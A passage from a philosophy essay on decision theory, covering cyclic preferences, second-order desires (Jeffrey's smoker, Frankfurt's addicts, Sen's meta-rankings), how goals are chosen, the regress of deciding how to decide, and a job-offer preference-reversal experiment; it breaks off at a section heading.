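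The dilemma returns if people can adopt any goal they like. When we accuse Maurice of a cycle, he can say he was pursuing the goal in the second row. Herb can adopt the goal of never buying a Fiat when he could have a Volkswagen, a Volkswagen when he could have a Renault, or a Renault when he could have a Fiat, and his preferences fit that goal perfectly. Kim allows a person to adopt any goal for a given decision, and he moves the criticism of bad goals to a separate deliberation about which goal to adopt. So under the theory, we cannot criticize Herb's new preferences until we have grounds to criticize his new goal.

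Some limits remain even without a standard for goals. A goal can only select values that the person has, and Kim takes values to be fairly stable, so Herb would need a standing desire about which shares he refuses. If he told his broker last week that he only wanted to make money, we have reason to doubt that the new goal explains what he did. Kim describes someone who prefers London to Dubai, Dubai to Singapore, and Singapore to London as unintelligible, because it is hard to tell what values these preferences express. Maurice avoids this problem because he has told us what values his preferences express.

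Kim's theory is more permissive than moderate Humeanism in another respect, because it requires coherence only within a single decision problem. Suppose Maurice receives the three offers on different days. On Monday he wants to avoid boredom and chooses home over Rome. On Tuesday he wants to avoid fear and chooses Rome over mountaineering. On Wednesday he wants to avoid cowardice and chooses mountaineering over home. He violates no coherence requirement of Kim's theory, and we don't have to split any outcome into two to reach that result. To criticize him, we would need to show that his goals on different days should fit together.

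### Can a finer description repair a cycle?

Broome's argument assumes that we can always remove a cycle by describing the outcomes in more detail. Kim doubts this. Suppose A′, B′ and C′ are the acts A, B and C described more fully. Following Leonard Savage, Kim holds that a coherent agent's preferences over the detailed versions must mirror her preferences over the originals. If she has a cycle among A, B and C but none among A′, B′ and C′, her two sets of preferences conflict, so the extra detail has not made her coherent.

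Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, which Mamou applies to Maurice, makes it easier to assess this claim. In Jeffrey's theory, the desirability of a coarse outcome is the average of the desirabilities of the ways it could come about, weighted by their probabilities. Let p be the probability that Maurice's staying at home would not be cowardly. Then

Des(home) = p × Des(home, not cowardly) + (1 − p) × Des(home, cowardly).

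Suppose the four outcomes in his ranking have desirabilities of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Then Des(home) = 3p. He should prefer home to Rome only if p is above 2/3, and mountaineering to home only if p is below 1/3. No value of p satisfies both conditions. So if Maurice really were ranking the coarse outcome "home", Kim would be right that splitting it could not make his preferences consistent.

But Maurice can reply that he was never ranking it. When the alternative is Rome, he knows that staying at home is not cowardly, so p is 1. When the alternative is the mountains, p is 0. The word "home" referred to a different outcome in each choice, and neither set of preferences he actually had contains a cycle. Kim's condition also assumes one detailed act for each original act, but Maurice has two for staying at home. So Kim's claim is true of genuine refinements, but it does not answer Broome, who can say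 that the coarse description of Maurice's preferences was wrong from the start. The claim does count against someone who ranked the coarse outcomes and thought of the finer ones only after we pointed out the cycle.

### One state of affairs under two descriptions

José Luis Bermúdez doubts that any rule for individuating outcomes can serve all the purposes of decision theory. Buchak (2009), reviewing his book *Decision Theory and Rationality*, distinguishes three of these purposes: guiding an agent's choices, assessing them, and explaining or predicting them. In one example, from an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people. Most people prefer saving 200 for certain to a one-third chance of saving everyone. But when the same options are described as 400 people dying for certain or a two-thirds chance that all 600 die, most prefer the gamble. In another example, from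 Frederic Schick, a surgeon operating on a murderer cares differently about "the patient lives" and "the murderer lives".

We could always treat two descriptions of the same state of affairs as the same outcome. This would give us a clear basis for criticizing the surgeon but would not explain his attitudes. Schick explains them by how the surgeon understands the outcome, but this leaves us no basis for criticizing that understanding. Bermúdez argues that Broome's justifiers do not solve the problem, because we need to know which preferences are rational before we can tell which differences are justifiers.

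We can use goals to distinguish Maurice's case from the surgeon's without this circularity. Maurice's two stays at home differ in fact, because he has turned down the mountains in only one of them. If the surgeon knows that his patient is the murderer, his two descriptions pick out an outcome with the same properties. His goal might be to save whoever is on the table, or it might make the patient's crimes relevant, but neither goal gives him a reason to value one description above the other. This does not explain why he still values them differently.

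Bermúdez concludes that decision theory cannot serve any of the three purposes, because it cannot serve one without the others. Buchak is not convinced. She suggests that we might assess how someone set up a problem even if they could not have used the theory to do so. Or, she suggests, setting up a problem badly might be a different fault from the irrationality that decision theory is about. Kim's distinction between pursuing a goal and choosing one fits the second suggestion well.

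Filipović proposes that we stop splitting outcomes, treat "home" as a single outcome, and accept that Maurice's preferences are both intransitive and rational, because not every kind of decision requires transitivity. Maurice could find all three holidays acceptable and take the first one he is offered, in which case no dealer could lead him around the cycle. The difficulty is that Herb could do the same with his shares. Filipović would judge a method of choosing by how well it performs in a given environment. That standard is easy to define for Herb, who wants a high return, but to define it for Maurice we would first have to know what he wants from his holiday.

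## A smoker who would rather not want to smoke

Maurice may want one thing from his holiday but wish he wanted another. He could wish that mountains did not frighten him, or that he cared less about cowardice. Richard Jeffrey discussed such attitudes in "Preference among Preferences" (The Journal of Philosophy, 1974). His example is a smoker who prefers smoking to abstaining but would prefer to have the opposite preference. If her wish has authority over her other desires, it might serve as a goal and determine how she should rank the outcomes.

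### Why the smoker does not contradict herself

Let S stand for smoking and A for abstaining. The smoker's two preferences are

S ≻ A

(A ≻ S) ≻ (S ≻ A).

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers usually take it to be part of the meaning of strict preference that nobody who prefers one option to another also prefers the second to the first. The smoker meets this condition because she prefers smoking to abstaining and does not also prefer abstaining to smoking. Her second-order preference compares two conditions she could be in, preferring to smoke and preferring to abstain, much as a poor person can prefer being rich. Jeffrey can express it because the objects of preference in his theory are propositions, and "she prefers smoking to abstaining" is a proposition.

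A more serious objection is that a rational person must prefer to have the preferences she already has. Suppose that smoking is worth 6 to the smoker and abstaining is worth 3, regardless of which she prefers, and that she always does what she prefers. She now prefers smoking, so she smokes and gets 6. If she preferred abstaining, she would abstain and get 3. She is therefore better off, by her own valuation, preferring to smoke, and the objection concludes that her wish not to want to smoke makes no sense.

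This argument assumes that her preference matters to her only because of what it leads her to do. But a smoker may also mind the craving, or mind having to fight it. Her utilities might then be:

| | She prefers smoking | She prefers abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| **She smokes** | 6 | 0 |
| **She abstains** | 3 | 10 |

As long as she prefers smoking, she is better off smoking. But if she lost that preference, she would abstain without a struggle, an outcome worth 10 to her, so she would rather lose it. "Abstaining" covers two outcomes here, one with a struggle and one without, just as "home" covered two for Maurice. Her ranking of all four outcomes is complete and transitive.

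### Three addicts

Three years before Jeffrey's article appeared, Harry Frankfurt had used desires about desires to explain what it is to have free will. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some other desire. A person's will, as Frankfurt uses the word, is the desire that actually moves her to act, and a second-order volition is a desire that a particular desire be her will. Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, illustrates the difference with a man who wants to crave heroin because he is curious about what the craving is like. If he doesn't want the craving to move him to take the drug, he has a second-order desire for it but no second-order volition in its favor.

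Frankfurt compares three people addicted to the same drug. The unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to win. It loses, so he does not have the will he wants. The willing addict is happy for his craving to move him. *Frankfurt's Theory*, a set of university notes, explains that if a desire to abstain ever took over, he would do whatever was necessary to get the desire for the drug back. The wanton addict has no second-order volitions about his addiction, meaning that he does not care which of his desires wins. He may still feel the same conflict as the unwilling addict, and he may reason carefully about how to obtain the drug.

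Jeffrey's smoker resembles the unwilling addict, who wants to refrain even while the craving lasts, but she need not share that volition. Given the utilities in the table, she wants to be rid of the craving, but as long as she has it she would rather smoke than resist, so she has no second-order volition to abstain tonight. If she did have one and smoked anyway, Frankfurt would say that her will was not free, which is a different criticism from calling her irrational.

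### Rankings of rankings

Amartya Sen, who described the polite dinner guest, extended the idea from single preferences to whole rankings. In *Rational Fools* (Sen, 1977), he objected to economists' habit of using one ranking to represent a person's interests, her idea of what should be done and her actual choices. He proposed adding a meta-ranking, which ranks the possible rankings of outcomes. A person could use it, for example, to say which preferences would be morally better than her own.

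Sen applies this to the prisoner's dilemma. In the version that MacIntosh uses in *Co-operative Solutions to the Prisoner's Dilemma*, each payoff is 1 higher than in Dietrich and List's example, so the payoffs run from 4 for a lone defector to 1 for a lone cooperator. One of the players, whom we can call Ann, could rank the four outcomes in any of 24 ways without ties. Three of them matter here:

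| Ann's ranking | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-interested** | only Ann defects | both cooperate | both defect | only Ann cooperates |
| **Assurance** | both cooperate | only Ann defects | both defect | only Ann cooperates |
| **Other-regarding** | both cooperate | only Ann cooperates | only Ann defects | both defect |

Whatever the other player does, Ann does better to defect with the self-interested ranking and to cooperate with the other-regarding ranking. With the assurance ranking, she should cooperate only if she is confident enough that he will. If we give that ranking's four outcomes utilities of 4, 3, 2 and 1, she needs to be more than 50 percent confident.

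If both players act on their self-interested rankings, they defect and get 2 each. If they acted on other-regarding rankings, they would cooperate and get 3 each, which both prefer even by the self-interested ranking. Sen's moral meta-ranking puts the other-regarding ranking first, the assurance ranking second and the self-interested ranking last. Even if Ann cannot bring herself to cooperate with someone who may defect, she can learn from the meta-ranking that assurance preferences would be an improvement, which she could not learn from a single ranking of the outcomes, however moral.

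Self-interest alone gives Ann no reason to make the change. Acting on the other-regarding ranking lowers her payoff from 4 to 3 if the other player is going to cooperate, and from 2 to 1 if he is going to defect. She needs another basis for her meta-ranking, such as a moral view or a belief that he can tell which ranking she acts on and will act on the same one. With that belief, she is in effect choosing between payoffs of 3 and 2. Sen says little about how much authority a meta-ranking has over what someone should choose, so he does not tell us whether Ann is irrational if she ranks the other-regarding ranking first and then defects.

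### When a wish about preferences can serve as a goal

Kim says that higher-order desires and meta-preferences can function as goals, as can other attitudes. The marathon runner who resolves to finish unless it causes lasting damage need not have any view about her own desires. And many wishes about one's desires could not guide a choice.

Suppose that after dinner the smoker can have a cigarette, a piece of nicotine gum or nothing. She can rank these outcomes in six ways if there are no ties. The table shows which rankings would satisfy each of three wishes she might have about her preferences.

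| Ranking, from best to worst | Not to want a cigarette most | To prefer nothing to a cigarette | To rank the options by health |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cigarette, gum, nothing** | No | No | No |
| **Cigarette, nothing, gum** | No | No | No |
| **Gum, cigarette, nothing** | Yes | No | No |
| **Gum, nothing, cigarette** | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Nothing, cigarette, gum** | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Nothing, gum, cigarette** | Yes | Yes | Yes |

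The wish to rank the options by health allows only one ranking, so it can guide this choice as fully as a goal does. The wish to prefer having nothing to having a cigarette allows three rankings. None of them puts the cigarette first, so the wish rules out smoking, but she can still choose either gum or nothing. The wish not to want a cigarette most allows four rankings, and these also rule out smoking as long as there is gum in the house. Without gum, one of the four ranks the cigarette above nothing and the other three rank it below, so the wish no longer determines whether she should smoke. A wish can therefore guide her even if it allows several rankings, provided that they agree about the choice she faces.

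If she wishes only that her preferences were transitive, all six rankings satisfy that wish, so it gives her no guidance. A wish to like opera doesn't help either, because it concerns different outcomes.

The woman crossing the city has a more useful wish. She hates crowds and would rather not care about them. If she leaves comfort out, her only remaining goals are punctuality and thrift. The subway ride is as punctual as the faster taxi ride and much cheaper, and the late taxi ride is as expensive as the punctual one. So she should rank the subway first, the punctual taxi second and the late taxi last, without having to decide how many dollars punctuality is worth. But if the subway might break down, she has to compare arriving late for $3 with arriving on time for $30, and her wish about crowds does not help her do that.

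Wishes about preferences may also be impossible to satisfy together. For the sake of her health, the smoker might wish she preferred nothing to a cigarette. She might also wish she preferred a cigarette to gum, because she finds chewing undignified, and gum to nothing, because she snaps at her family without nicotine. Each wish is sensible, but no ranking satisfies all three. Three outcomes form three pairs, so with one wish per pair there are eight possible sets of wishes. Six correspond to the rankings in the table, and the other two, including hers, are cyclic.

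Ji (2025), in *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing*, gives axioms under which an agent's wishes about her preferences identify one ideal ranking of outcomes. In Ji's model, the agent likes a preference if she prefers behaving as if she held it. For example, she likes preferring no cigarette to a cigarette if she values willingly turning down a cigarette more than willingly taking one. A smoker might then value turning down a cigarette at a party more than spending the evening somewhere that had none. But the agent also has an ordinary preference over outcomes, separate from her ideal one. The axioms therefore show when there is an ideal ranking to follow, but not that she is irrational if she doesn't follow it.

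Kim's definition implies another condition, because a goal ranks outcomes through the person's values. Only five rankings of the runner's six outcomes are compatible with valuing success and health. Out of guilt, she might wish that she preferred stopping with permanent damage to finishing healthy, but no goal that selects those two values could give her that ranking. Her wish could serve as a goal only if she also had another value that favored the damage, such as a desire to be punished.

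### Does a second-order desire have authority over the others?

Watson objects to Frankfurt that a second-order volition is only one more desire. The unwilling addict craves the drug but also wants to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to win. Watson argues that this second-order desire just adds to the conflict. The addict may not care whether it is satisfied, in which case he is a wanton about his own second-order desires. A third-order desire would not help, since he might not care about that one either.

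Frankfurt foresaw the regress and replied that once a person identifies decisively with one of his first-order desires, he has no further questions about higher orders to answer. Watson thinks this reply either cuts the regress off arbitrarily or abandons the original idea. If decisive commitment gives a desire its special status, the desire's order does not matter. People can commit themselves directly to a course of action, and Watson believes they usually do. They ask what is most worth doing, and their reasons for doing it are also reasons to want to act on the corresponding desire.

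Watson's alternative relies on the difference between desiring something and valuing it. He uses "value" more narrowly than Kim does, since he holds that a person must think something good to value it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his racquet into his opponent's face without seeing anything good in doing so. Valuing differs from mere desire in the source of the want rather than its object. Someone may want to eat because she is hungry or because she wants to be well nourished, and only the second reason need involve a judgment about what is good.

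Second-order desires can also come from something other than such a judgment. Watson describes people whose upbringing has left them averse to divorce even though they no longer see any justification for staying married. The smoker may similarly wish to lose her craving only because her parents taught her to be ashamed of it. If she now sees nothing wrong with a cigarette after dinner, it is hard to see why her wish should have more authority than the craving.

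One could ask Watson in turn why a person's evaluations should have authority over her. He answers that she can reject some of her ends and principles only from the standpoint of others she accepts. If she rejected all of them at once, she would have no point of view from which to judge. This explains why she needs some evaluations, but not why any particular one should prevail. Watson also accepts that a person's standpoint can contain conflicts she cannot resolve.

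On Watson's account, the smoker acts against her values when she lights up if she judges that, all things considered, she should abstain. She must make this judgment in a cool moment and without deceiving herself, because a craving can make a cigarette seem worthwhile while it lasts. If in such a moment she thinks an occasional cigarette is worth having and merely regrets craving it, then lighting up goes against her second-order desire but not her values. Watson admits that his distinction does not separate weakness of will from compulsion, so if she does act against her values, more is needed to say whether she is irrational or unable to stop.

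In *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, David Lewis (2009) gives second-order desires a more important role. He holds that to value something is to desire to desire it, and that something is a value exactly when we would tend to value it in ideal conditions, which include imagining it as fully as possible. If the smoker desires cigarettes but desires to desire abstaining, she values abstaining rather than smoking.

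A teenager might dislike cigarettes but wish she liked them because all her friends smoke. On this account she values smoking, but smoking may still not be a value, since she might lose the wish if she fully imagined a lifetime of smoking and its effects on her lungs. Her wish is of the same order as the smoker's, so if only one of them reflects a real value, the difference must lie in what each would wish under ideal conditions. Even if abstaining is a value, someone who smokes is still doing what she most desires. Calling her irrational requires the further claim that rational people act on what they value when it differs from what they desire.

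The philosopher Donald Bruckner argues that instrumental rationality does not require a person's first-order preferences to match her second-order ones. He rejects the view that second-order preferences override first-order ones, and also the weaker view that a preference gains force when the person prefers to have it. The teenager's case supports him, at least against the first view. If second-order preferences did override first-order ones, her wish to like cigarettes would make it irrational for her to refuse one she expects to dislike.

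Bruckner holds that second-order preferences matter only when evaluating acts that would change or preserve one's first-order preferences. The smoker would rather not want a cigarette, but that does not make it irrational for her to enjoy one tonight. But if someone offers her a free and harmless pill that would remove the craving, she should take it, because abstaining without the craving is worth 10 to her and smoking with the craving is worth only 6.

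Smoking can itself preserve the craving. Abstaining tonight would lower the smoker's utility for the evening by 3, from 6 to 3. Suppose it would also raise the chance that she is free of the craving for the next thirty evenings, and that her utilities can be added across evenings. Each evening without the craving is worth 4 more to her than an evening of smoking, or 120 over the thirty evenings. She should therefore abstain tonight if doing so raises that chance by more than 3/120, or 2.5 percentage points. If it does and she smokes anyway, she acts against her own preferences, even without a rule that higher-order preferences must override lower-order ones.

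Bruckner recommends including second-order preferences in a person's ordinary preference ranking. Freedom from the craving then becomes one more thing the smoker wants, alongside health and the pleasure of smoking. Her wish is then more like a value in Kim's sense than a goal. She still has to decide how much of tonight's pleasure to give up for a better chance of losing the craving, because the wish alone does not determine that.

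The wish not to want to smoke also doesn't determine whether the pleasure of smoking should count at all. Watson describes a man who gives up sex for a more fulfilling life and regards this as a real loss. He contrasts him with a man who thinks that his sexual desires are the work of the devil and sees no loss in frustrating them. Two smokers who wish they did not want cigarettes may differ in the same way. If one of them counts the pleasure but puts health first, she will still smoke when she is sure that a cigarette would do no harm. The other gives the pleasure no weight, so she has no reason to smoke even then.

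For Kim, whether it is irrational for the smoker to light up depends on the goal she has adopted for this decision. If her goal is to put health first, she should have nothing, and her preference for a cigarette, however strong, conflicts with that goal. If her goal is to enjoy the evening, she may light up while wishing she did not want to. Her wish makes smoking irrational only if she has made it her goal or if it affects which goal she ought to adopt.

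Kim's account therefore avoids Watson's objection to Frankfurt, because a goal does not get its role from being a higher-order desire. A goal is closer to what Watson describes as a commitment to a course of action. But Watson expects such a commitment to rest on a judgment about what is worth doing, whereas Kim lets the smoker adopt any goal for the decision. Even if she thinks, on calm reflection, that one cigarette is not worth the damage to her health, she can adopt the goal of enjoying the evening and smoke without her preference conflicting with her goal. To criticize her, we would have to show that she should have adopted a different goal.

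## A bet that comes with a flogging and how to choose a goal

We need a way to assess goals before we can criticize the smoker who lights up to have a pleasant evening. Kim offers an easier case to start with, in which Steve must evaluate two bets with the same expected gain in money, but one comes with a guaranteed flogging.

Suppose each bet pays $100 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If Steve's only goal is to make as much money as possible, each bet is worth $50 to him and the flogging is irrelevant. He is indifferent between the bets, so he might as well pick one at random and take an even chance of a flogging. His preferences are coherent and fit his goal, yet he seems to have made a mistake.

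### Steve's mistake

Kim agrees, but thinks the mistake lies in Steve's goal. Choosing a goal is also a decision problem, whose options are the goals he could adopt. Steve is first-order rational because his preferences between the bets are coherent and fit his goal. To be second-order rational, he would also need coherent and properly constructed preferences about which goal to adopt. This doesn't require him to have desires about his desires, like the smoker's.

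Steve could instead aim for as much money as possible while minimizing pain. Kim claims that, however the world turned out, Steve would do no worse by his own standards if he adopted this broader goal. If he sticks with money alone, he is myopic, which is a different fault from having cyclic preferences. We can understand what a myopic person is trying to do, but he hasn't reflected enough on whether to do it.

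The claim is true if both bets depend on the same toss and pain only breaks ties. Steve then gets the same money whether or not he picks the bet with the flogging. He doesn't need to put a dollar value on the flogging, because his *ceteris paribus* preference against pain is enough to decide between the bets.

But two bets can have the same expected gain and pay out in different circumstances. Suppose the plain bet pays $1,000 on heads and the bet with the flogging pays $1,000 on tails. With the broader goal, Steve takes the plain bet. If the coin lands tails, he gets nothing, when he could have had $1,000 and a flogging. If he would accept a flogging for $1,000, he has ended up with the outcome he likes less. So the claim should be about what he can expect when he chooses. Using pain to break ties never lowers his expected winnings, and it spares him pain whenever accepting it wouldn't raise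 them.

The broader goal can also mean several things, which give different advice when the bet with the flogging has a higher expected gain:

| Steve's goal | Same expected gain | $10 more with the flogging | $1,000 more with the flogging |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Money only** | either bet | flogging | flogging |
| **Money, with pain breaking ties** | plain bet | flogging | flogging |
| **Money, counting a flogging as a loss of $500** | plain bet | plain bet | flogging |
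| **No flogging, then money** | plain bet | plain bet | plain bet |

The three broader goals agree about the original case, so Steve doesn't need to decide which of them is best to see that he should not aim for money alone. But they disagree about the other two cases. If pain only breaks ties, he will accept a flogging for one extra cent, which seems almost as short-sighted as ignoring pain altogether.

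Steve needs a standard to choose among the broader goals. If he counts a flogging as a loss of $500, using pain only to break ties costs him $490 in the second case, and refusing every flogging costs him $500 in the third, so the goal that uses the $500 figure comes out best. If he judges the goals by whether they avoid floggings, the goal of refusing every flogging comes out best. Each goal does at least as well as the others by its own standard, so this comparison only leads him back to the goal whose standard he used.

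Steve's values, in Kim's sense of the word, don't determine how much money a flogging is worth, so they can't settle the matter either. If he has background desires that determine this, they leave no trade-off for his goal to determine. Kim raises the problem with an example in which one bet offers untold wealth and the other lasting euphoria. Kim asks whether it would be better to aim for wealth, euphoria or both, but doesn't answer.

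### Dressing for comfort

In another of Kim's examples, Steve dresses for comfort, and then the woman he has been pining for unexpectedly turns up at his work. He regrets being so short-sighted. According to Kim, he may regret his choice if and only if a different goal would have been best from the higher-order perspective and different clothes would have been best given that goal. If everything Steve owns is equally shabby, a better goal would have made no difference.

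It matters whether we judge the goal by what Steve knew that morning or by what happened later. Suppose wearing smart clothes loses him 1 unit of comfort whether or not he meets her, but gains him 50 units if he does, because of the impression they make. He should dress for romance only if the chance of meeting her is above 1/50. If she often visits his office, he really was short-sighted. But if he had good reason to put the chance at one in a thousand, comfort was the right goal and he was unlucky.

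Kim infers that if Steve's regret is reasonable, dressing as he did was in some sense irrational. This doesn't follow, because people can reasonably wish they had bought the winning lottery ticket without thinking it was irrational not to buy it. The flogging is a better example of a bad goal because Steve knew about the pain when he chose.

Considering the flogging also takes almost no effort. In other cases, a broader goal may take more thought than it is worth, and Kim insists that people have to leave out many relevant things. Steve would be foolish to spend the morning listing everyone he might meet. But deciding how much thought to give his clothes also takes thought.

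### Deciding how to decide

If Steve needs a goal to choose his clothes, he seems to need another goal to choose that goal, and so on. Lin describes a more general version in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*. Whenever we decide, we do so in some way, such as by using a certain rule or considering certain alternatives. Choosing how to decide is a higher-order problem, which we must also tackle in some way. People always stop somewhere, and the difficulty is explaining why it is rational to stop there.

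Holly Smith put the question in the title of her 1991 paper, *Deciding How to Decide: Is There a Regress Problem?* Kim doubts that there is a regress problem, because it is unclear that rationality requires us to be as rational as possible or to be rational at every level. *Decisions about decisions* gives the example of a patient who trusts her doctor and follows the rule of doing whatever the doctor suggests. She has decided how to decide, and it would be odd to call her irrational for having no rule for choosing such rules.

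Still, thinking about how to decide is sometimes worthwhile. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, imagines someone who can take either $100 or a bet on a 500-digit number. The bet pays nothing if the number is prime and $200 otherwise. He can see the number but doesn't know whether it is prime. Suppose he knows little mathematics and thinks the chances are even. Either choice is then worth $100 on average. If he tested the number first, he would get $150 on average, minus the cost of the test.

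Now suppose he is also unsure about the cost, which is equally likely to be $20 or $120. Testing the number is then worth $150 − $70 = $80, so he would do better to choose without testing. But if he can find out the cost for $5, he can run the test only if it is cheap. This is worth

½ × $130 + ½ × $100 − $5 = $110,

so it is worth going up a level. Lin's solution is, roughly, that he may stop once further deliberation about how to decide no longer clearly beats one of the acts available.

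Lipman asks whether we can describe such a person's options completely. Let D₀ be the actions he can take and S₀ what he is unsure about in choosing among them. D₁ adds the procedures for investigating S₀, such as testing the number. S₁ adds his uncertainty about those procedures, such as what they cost, and D₂ adds ways to investigate that. If D(S) is the set of all procedures available when his uncertainty is S, the regress ends at a stage α where

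D_α = D(S_α).

At that stage, his options already include every way he can reduce his uncertainty, and the description of his uncertainty already covers those options.

In general, no finite stage has this property, and neither does the collection of all of them. For example, a procedure could run a computation from stage 1, then one from stage 2, and so on forever. It uses only computations he could perform, but it does not belong to any finite stage. Lipman therefore continues the construction through the transfinite ordinals, which number the stages that come after all the finite ones.

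A history is a record of the computations performed so far and their results. If L is the set of possible results of a computation, a procedure can produce at most

1 + #L + (#L)² + (#L)³ + …

histories, where #L is the size of L. The cofinality of a limit stage is the length of the shortest sequence of earlier stages that climbs all the way to it. If the cofinality is greater than the number of histories any procedure can produce, and also greater than a fixed bound on how many components of his uncertainty one computation can use, no procedure can draw on stages all the way up. Every procedure then belongs to some earlier stage, so nothing new appears. Since there are stages with cofinalities as large as we like, the regress always ends at one of them.

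These stages are part of the theorist's description of the person, who doesn't have to go through them himself. Lipman concludes that we can consistently suppose that someone with limited reasoning ability chooses the option that seems best to him. The proof doesn't show how to construct the description, though, and it takes as given how good each option seems to him. Steve might be unsure how much a flogging hurts, and this theory could treat that as one more uncertainty. But if he has no view about how much money would make up for the pain, there may be nothing for him to compute.

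Trammell (2021), in *Fixed-point solutions to the regress problem in normative uncertainty*, deals with a regress closer to Steve's problem, in which someone is unsure how to evaluate acts. Suppose one standard makes accepting the flogging for $1,000 worth $900 to Steve, while another makes it worth −$500. He doesn't know whether to weight the two figures equally or give the higher one three times as much weight, so he gets either $200 or $550. If he is equally unsure how to combine these two figures, the same two methods give $375 and $462.50. Each step shrinks the gap to a quarter of what it was, and the figures approach about $433. In this example Steve can stop after one step, because both figures are already positive.

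Trammell proves that such hierarchies converge for any finite set of acts if the person thinks differences in how choiceworthy acts are have definite sizes and accepts some other fairly weak conditions. This helps someone who is unsure which standard is right. But if Steve gives no credence to standards that count pain, averaging over the standards he does accept won't give pain any weight.

The regress would also end if some aim were not up to us. Velleman (2014), in *The Possibility of Practical Reason*, argues that reasons for acting depend on a constitutive aim of action, which is whatever makes an action successful as an action. We wouldn't have to choose this aim, so we wouldn't need a further goal for choosing it. But an aim shared by every action may be too general to determine how much money would make up for a flogging.

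### Goals that justify themselves

Kim ends the regress by appealing to self-justifying goals. A goal is self-justifying if, judged by that goal, adopting it is at least as good as adopting any other. Kim's example is being a good son. Suppose Steve's mother needs a lift to the hospital on a day when he could earn $300 in overtime. If his goal is to be a good son, he will drive her, and if it is to make money, he will work. By the standard of being a good son, he should adopt the first goal, and he gets the same answer if he uses that standard at every level of the regress.

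Some goals fail this test. Suppose Steve wants to be asleep by midnight. If he makes that his goal, he watches the clock and has a 30 percent chance of succeeding. If he makes it his goal to finish a dull chapter, he has a 70 percent chance of being asleep by midnight. Judged by the goal of falling asleep, finishing the chapter is the better goal to adopt. Kim recognizes this kind of problem and imagines a Steve who always sabotages himself, so that aiming at something makes him likely to miss it. Kim suggests that there may be something pathological about someone who cannot adopt any self-justifying goal. Ordinary insomnia is less serious, because Steve can use the goal of sleeping to choose the chapter and then forget about sleeping, so the regress may stop one level higher.

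A goal worth adopting can also lead to disaster later. Parfit (2001) discusses a man who acquired a disposition to ignore threats, and this disposition once saved his life. Someone now threatens to blow him up unless he hands over a coconut. On David Gauthier's view, as Parfit interprets it, the man should keep the coconut and die, because his disposition has already done him more good than it will do him harm. Parfit treats this as an objection to the view. Similarly, Steve's good reason for adopting a goal last year does not show that he should act on it today. Kim's theory allows Steve to reconsider his goals for each decision, but he is still first-order rational if he acts on the old goal without reconsidering it.

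The main problem with self-justification is that it is too easy to achieve. The goal of making as much money as possible is self-justifying in Steve's original case, because he expects the same winnings whether or not he lets pain break ties. If he uses money as his standard at every level, he can justify his indifference to the flogging. Kim therefore cannot claim both that self-justification is enough for second-order rationality and that Steve is second-order irrational whatever standard he uses to choose goals.

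Kim has already argued that people can't consider everything relevant to a decision, so we can't require Steve to consider all his values when he chooses a goal. A more modest rule would require him to consider the values he can take into account with almost no effort. This rules out his indifference to the flogging, but it still doesn't determine how he should trade money against pain.

### Other standards for goals

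Perhaps Steve should instead judge a goal by how well it fits with his other goals and plans. *What Relations Can Hold Among Goals, and Why Does It Matter?* (Edvardsson Björnberg, 2009) draws on the work of Paul Thagard and Elijah Millgram, who hold that people choose actions and revise goals at the same time by looking for the most coherent plan. In their example, Howard, a decision theorist, has an offer from Harvard. He wants to advance science, keep his family happy and be happy himself. A computer program represents each goal and action as a unit in a network. Two units strengthen each other if one goal or action helps to achieve the other, and weaken each other if the goals or actions conflict. Goals that matter for their own sake get extra support from a unit that is always active.

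When the network settles, Howard takes the job, and comfort loses importance because it conflicts with excitement. But if his own comfort and his family's also matter for their own sake, he stays where he is. The method can therefore lead him to revise a goal, but the result depends on which goals get support from outside the network. Thagard and Millgram allow this support to come from sources other than coherence, such as biological needs or indoctrination, but they give Howard no test for whether a goal deserves it. Steve should prefer the plain bet if he gives any independent importance to avoiding pain; otherwise, the two bets remain tied.

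Besides coherence, Edvardsson Björnberg considers whether goals make success more likely, which is why people set them. Other things being equal, a goal does this better if it is precise, if people can tell how close they are to it, if they can achieve or at least approach it, and if it motivates them. Coherence alone is not enough, because vague goals and goals that people would achieve anyway rarely conflict with other goals.

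These criteria do not favor the broader goal. The goal of making as much money as possible is fairly precise, and Steve can measure his progress by counting his winnings. He can also act on the goal, and it evidently motivates him. A goal that includes minimizing pain is less precise until he says how much money he would give up to avoid pain. The criteria measure how well a goal guides him toward what he set out to achieve, so a goal can do well on all four and still be a bad one to have.

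Avoiding conflicts between goals does not favor the broader goal either, because if Steve cares only about money, he will never have to choose between money and comfort. Edvardsson Björnberg argues that conflicting goals are not always irrational, partly because people often cannot foresee the conflicts. For example, someone with $100 might adopt three goals that cost $40 each without noticing that she can afford only two. Edvardsson Björnberg adds that someone who wanted to rule out every conflict would have to avoid goals that involve any real commitment. It may be better to adopt the goals one cares about and deal with conflicts as they arise, which is a good reason for Steve to care about pain as well as money, even though it makes some choices harder.

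Waldner (1977), in *Decision Theory and the Rationality of Ends*, called for norms on desires and goals comparable to those on beliefs and choices of action. Beliefs should fit the evidence as well as one another, so the comparison suggests that goals should also meet a requirement beyond coherence. Some goals can be criticized on similar grounds, for example if Steve ignores the flogging because he imagines it will hardly hurt. But a Humean can make this criticism too, since the mistake is in a belief.

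Kim also remains a Humean in this respect, and holds that instrumental rationality is just coherence, as long as the agent's judgments about goals are among the things that must cohere. On this view, Steve's indifference is a mistake because he neglects his standing desire to avoid pain. Someone who knew exactly what a flogging was like and had no desire to avoid one could be indifferent between the bets without making that mistake. To call that person irrational, we would need a substantive standard for what people should want.

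## Two job offers ranked one way by choosing and another by matching

Steve's values did not tell him how much money would make up for a flogging. Psychologists have asked people about less painful trade-offs and found that the answers depend on the form of the question. Kim relies on an experiment that Fischer, Carmon and colleagues reported in *Goal-based construction of preferences* (1999). College students imagined two job offers that differed only in salary and vacation:

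| | Salary | Vacation |
|---|---|---|
| **Job A** | $31,500 | 15 days |
| **Job B** | $36,500 | 5 days |

The students first chose the offer they preferred or said they were indifferent. After some distractions, they saw job A again beside a job C, which came with 5 vacation days and no stated salary. They had to name the salary that would make C exactly as good as A. Most of them chose job B and later named a salary above $36,500, which implies they preferred job A to job B.

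### What the missing salary implies

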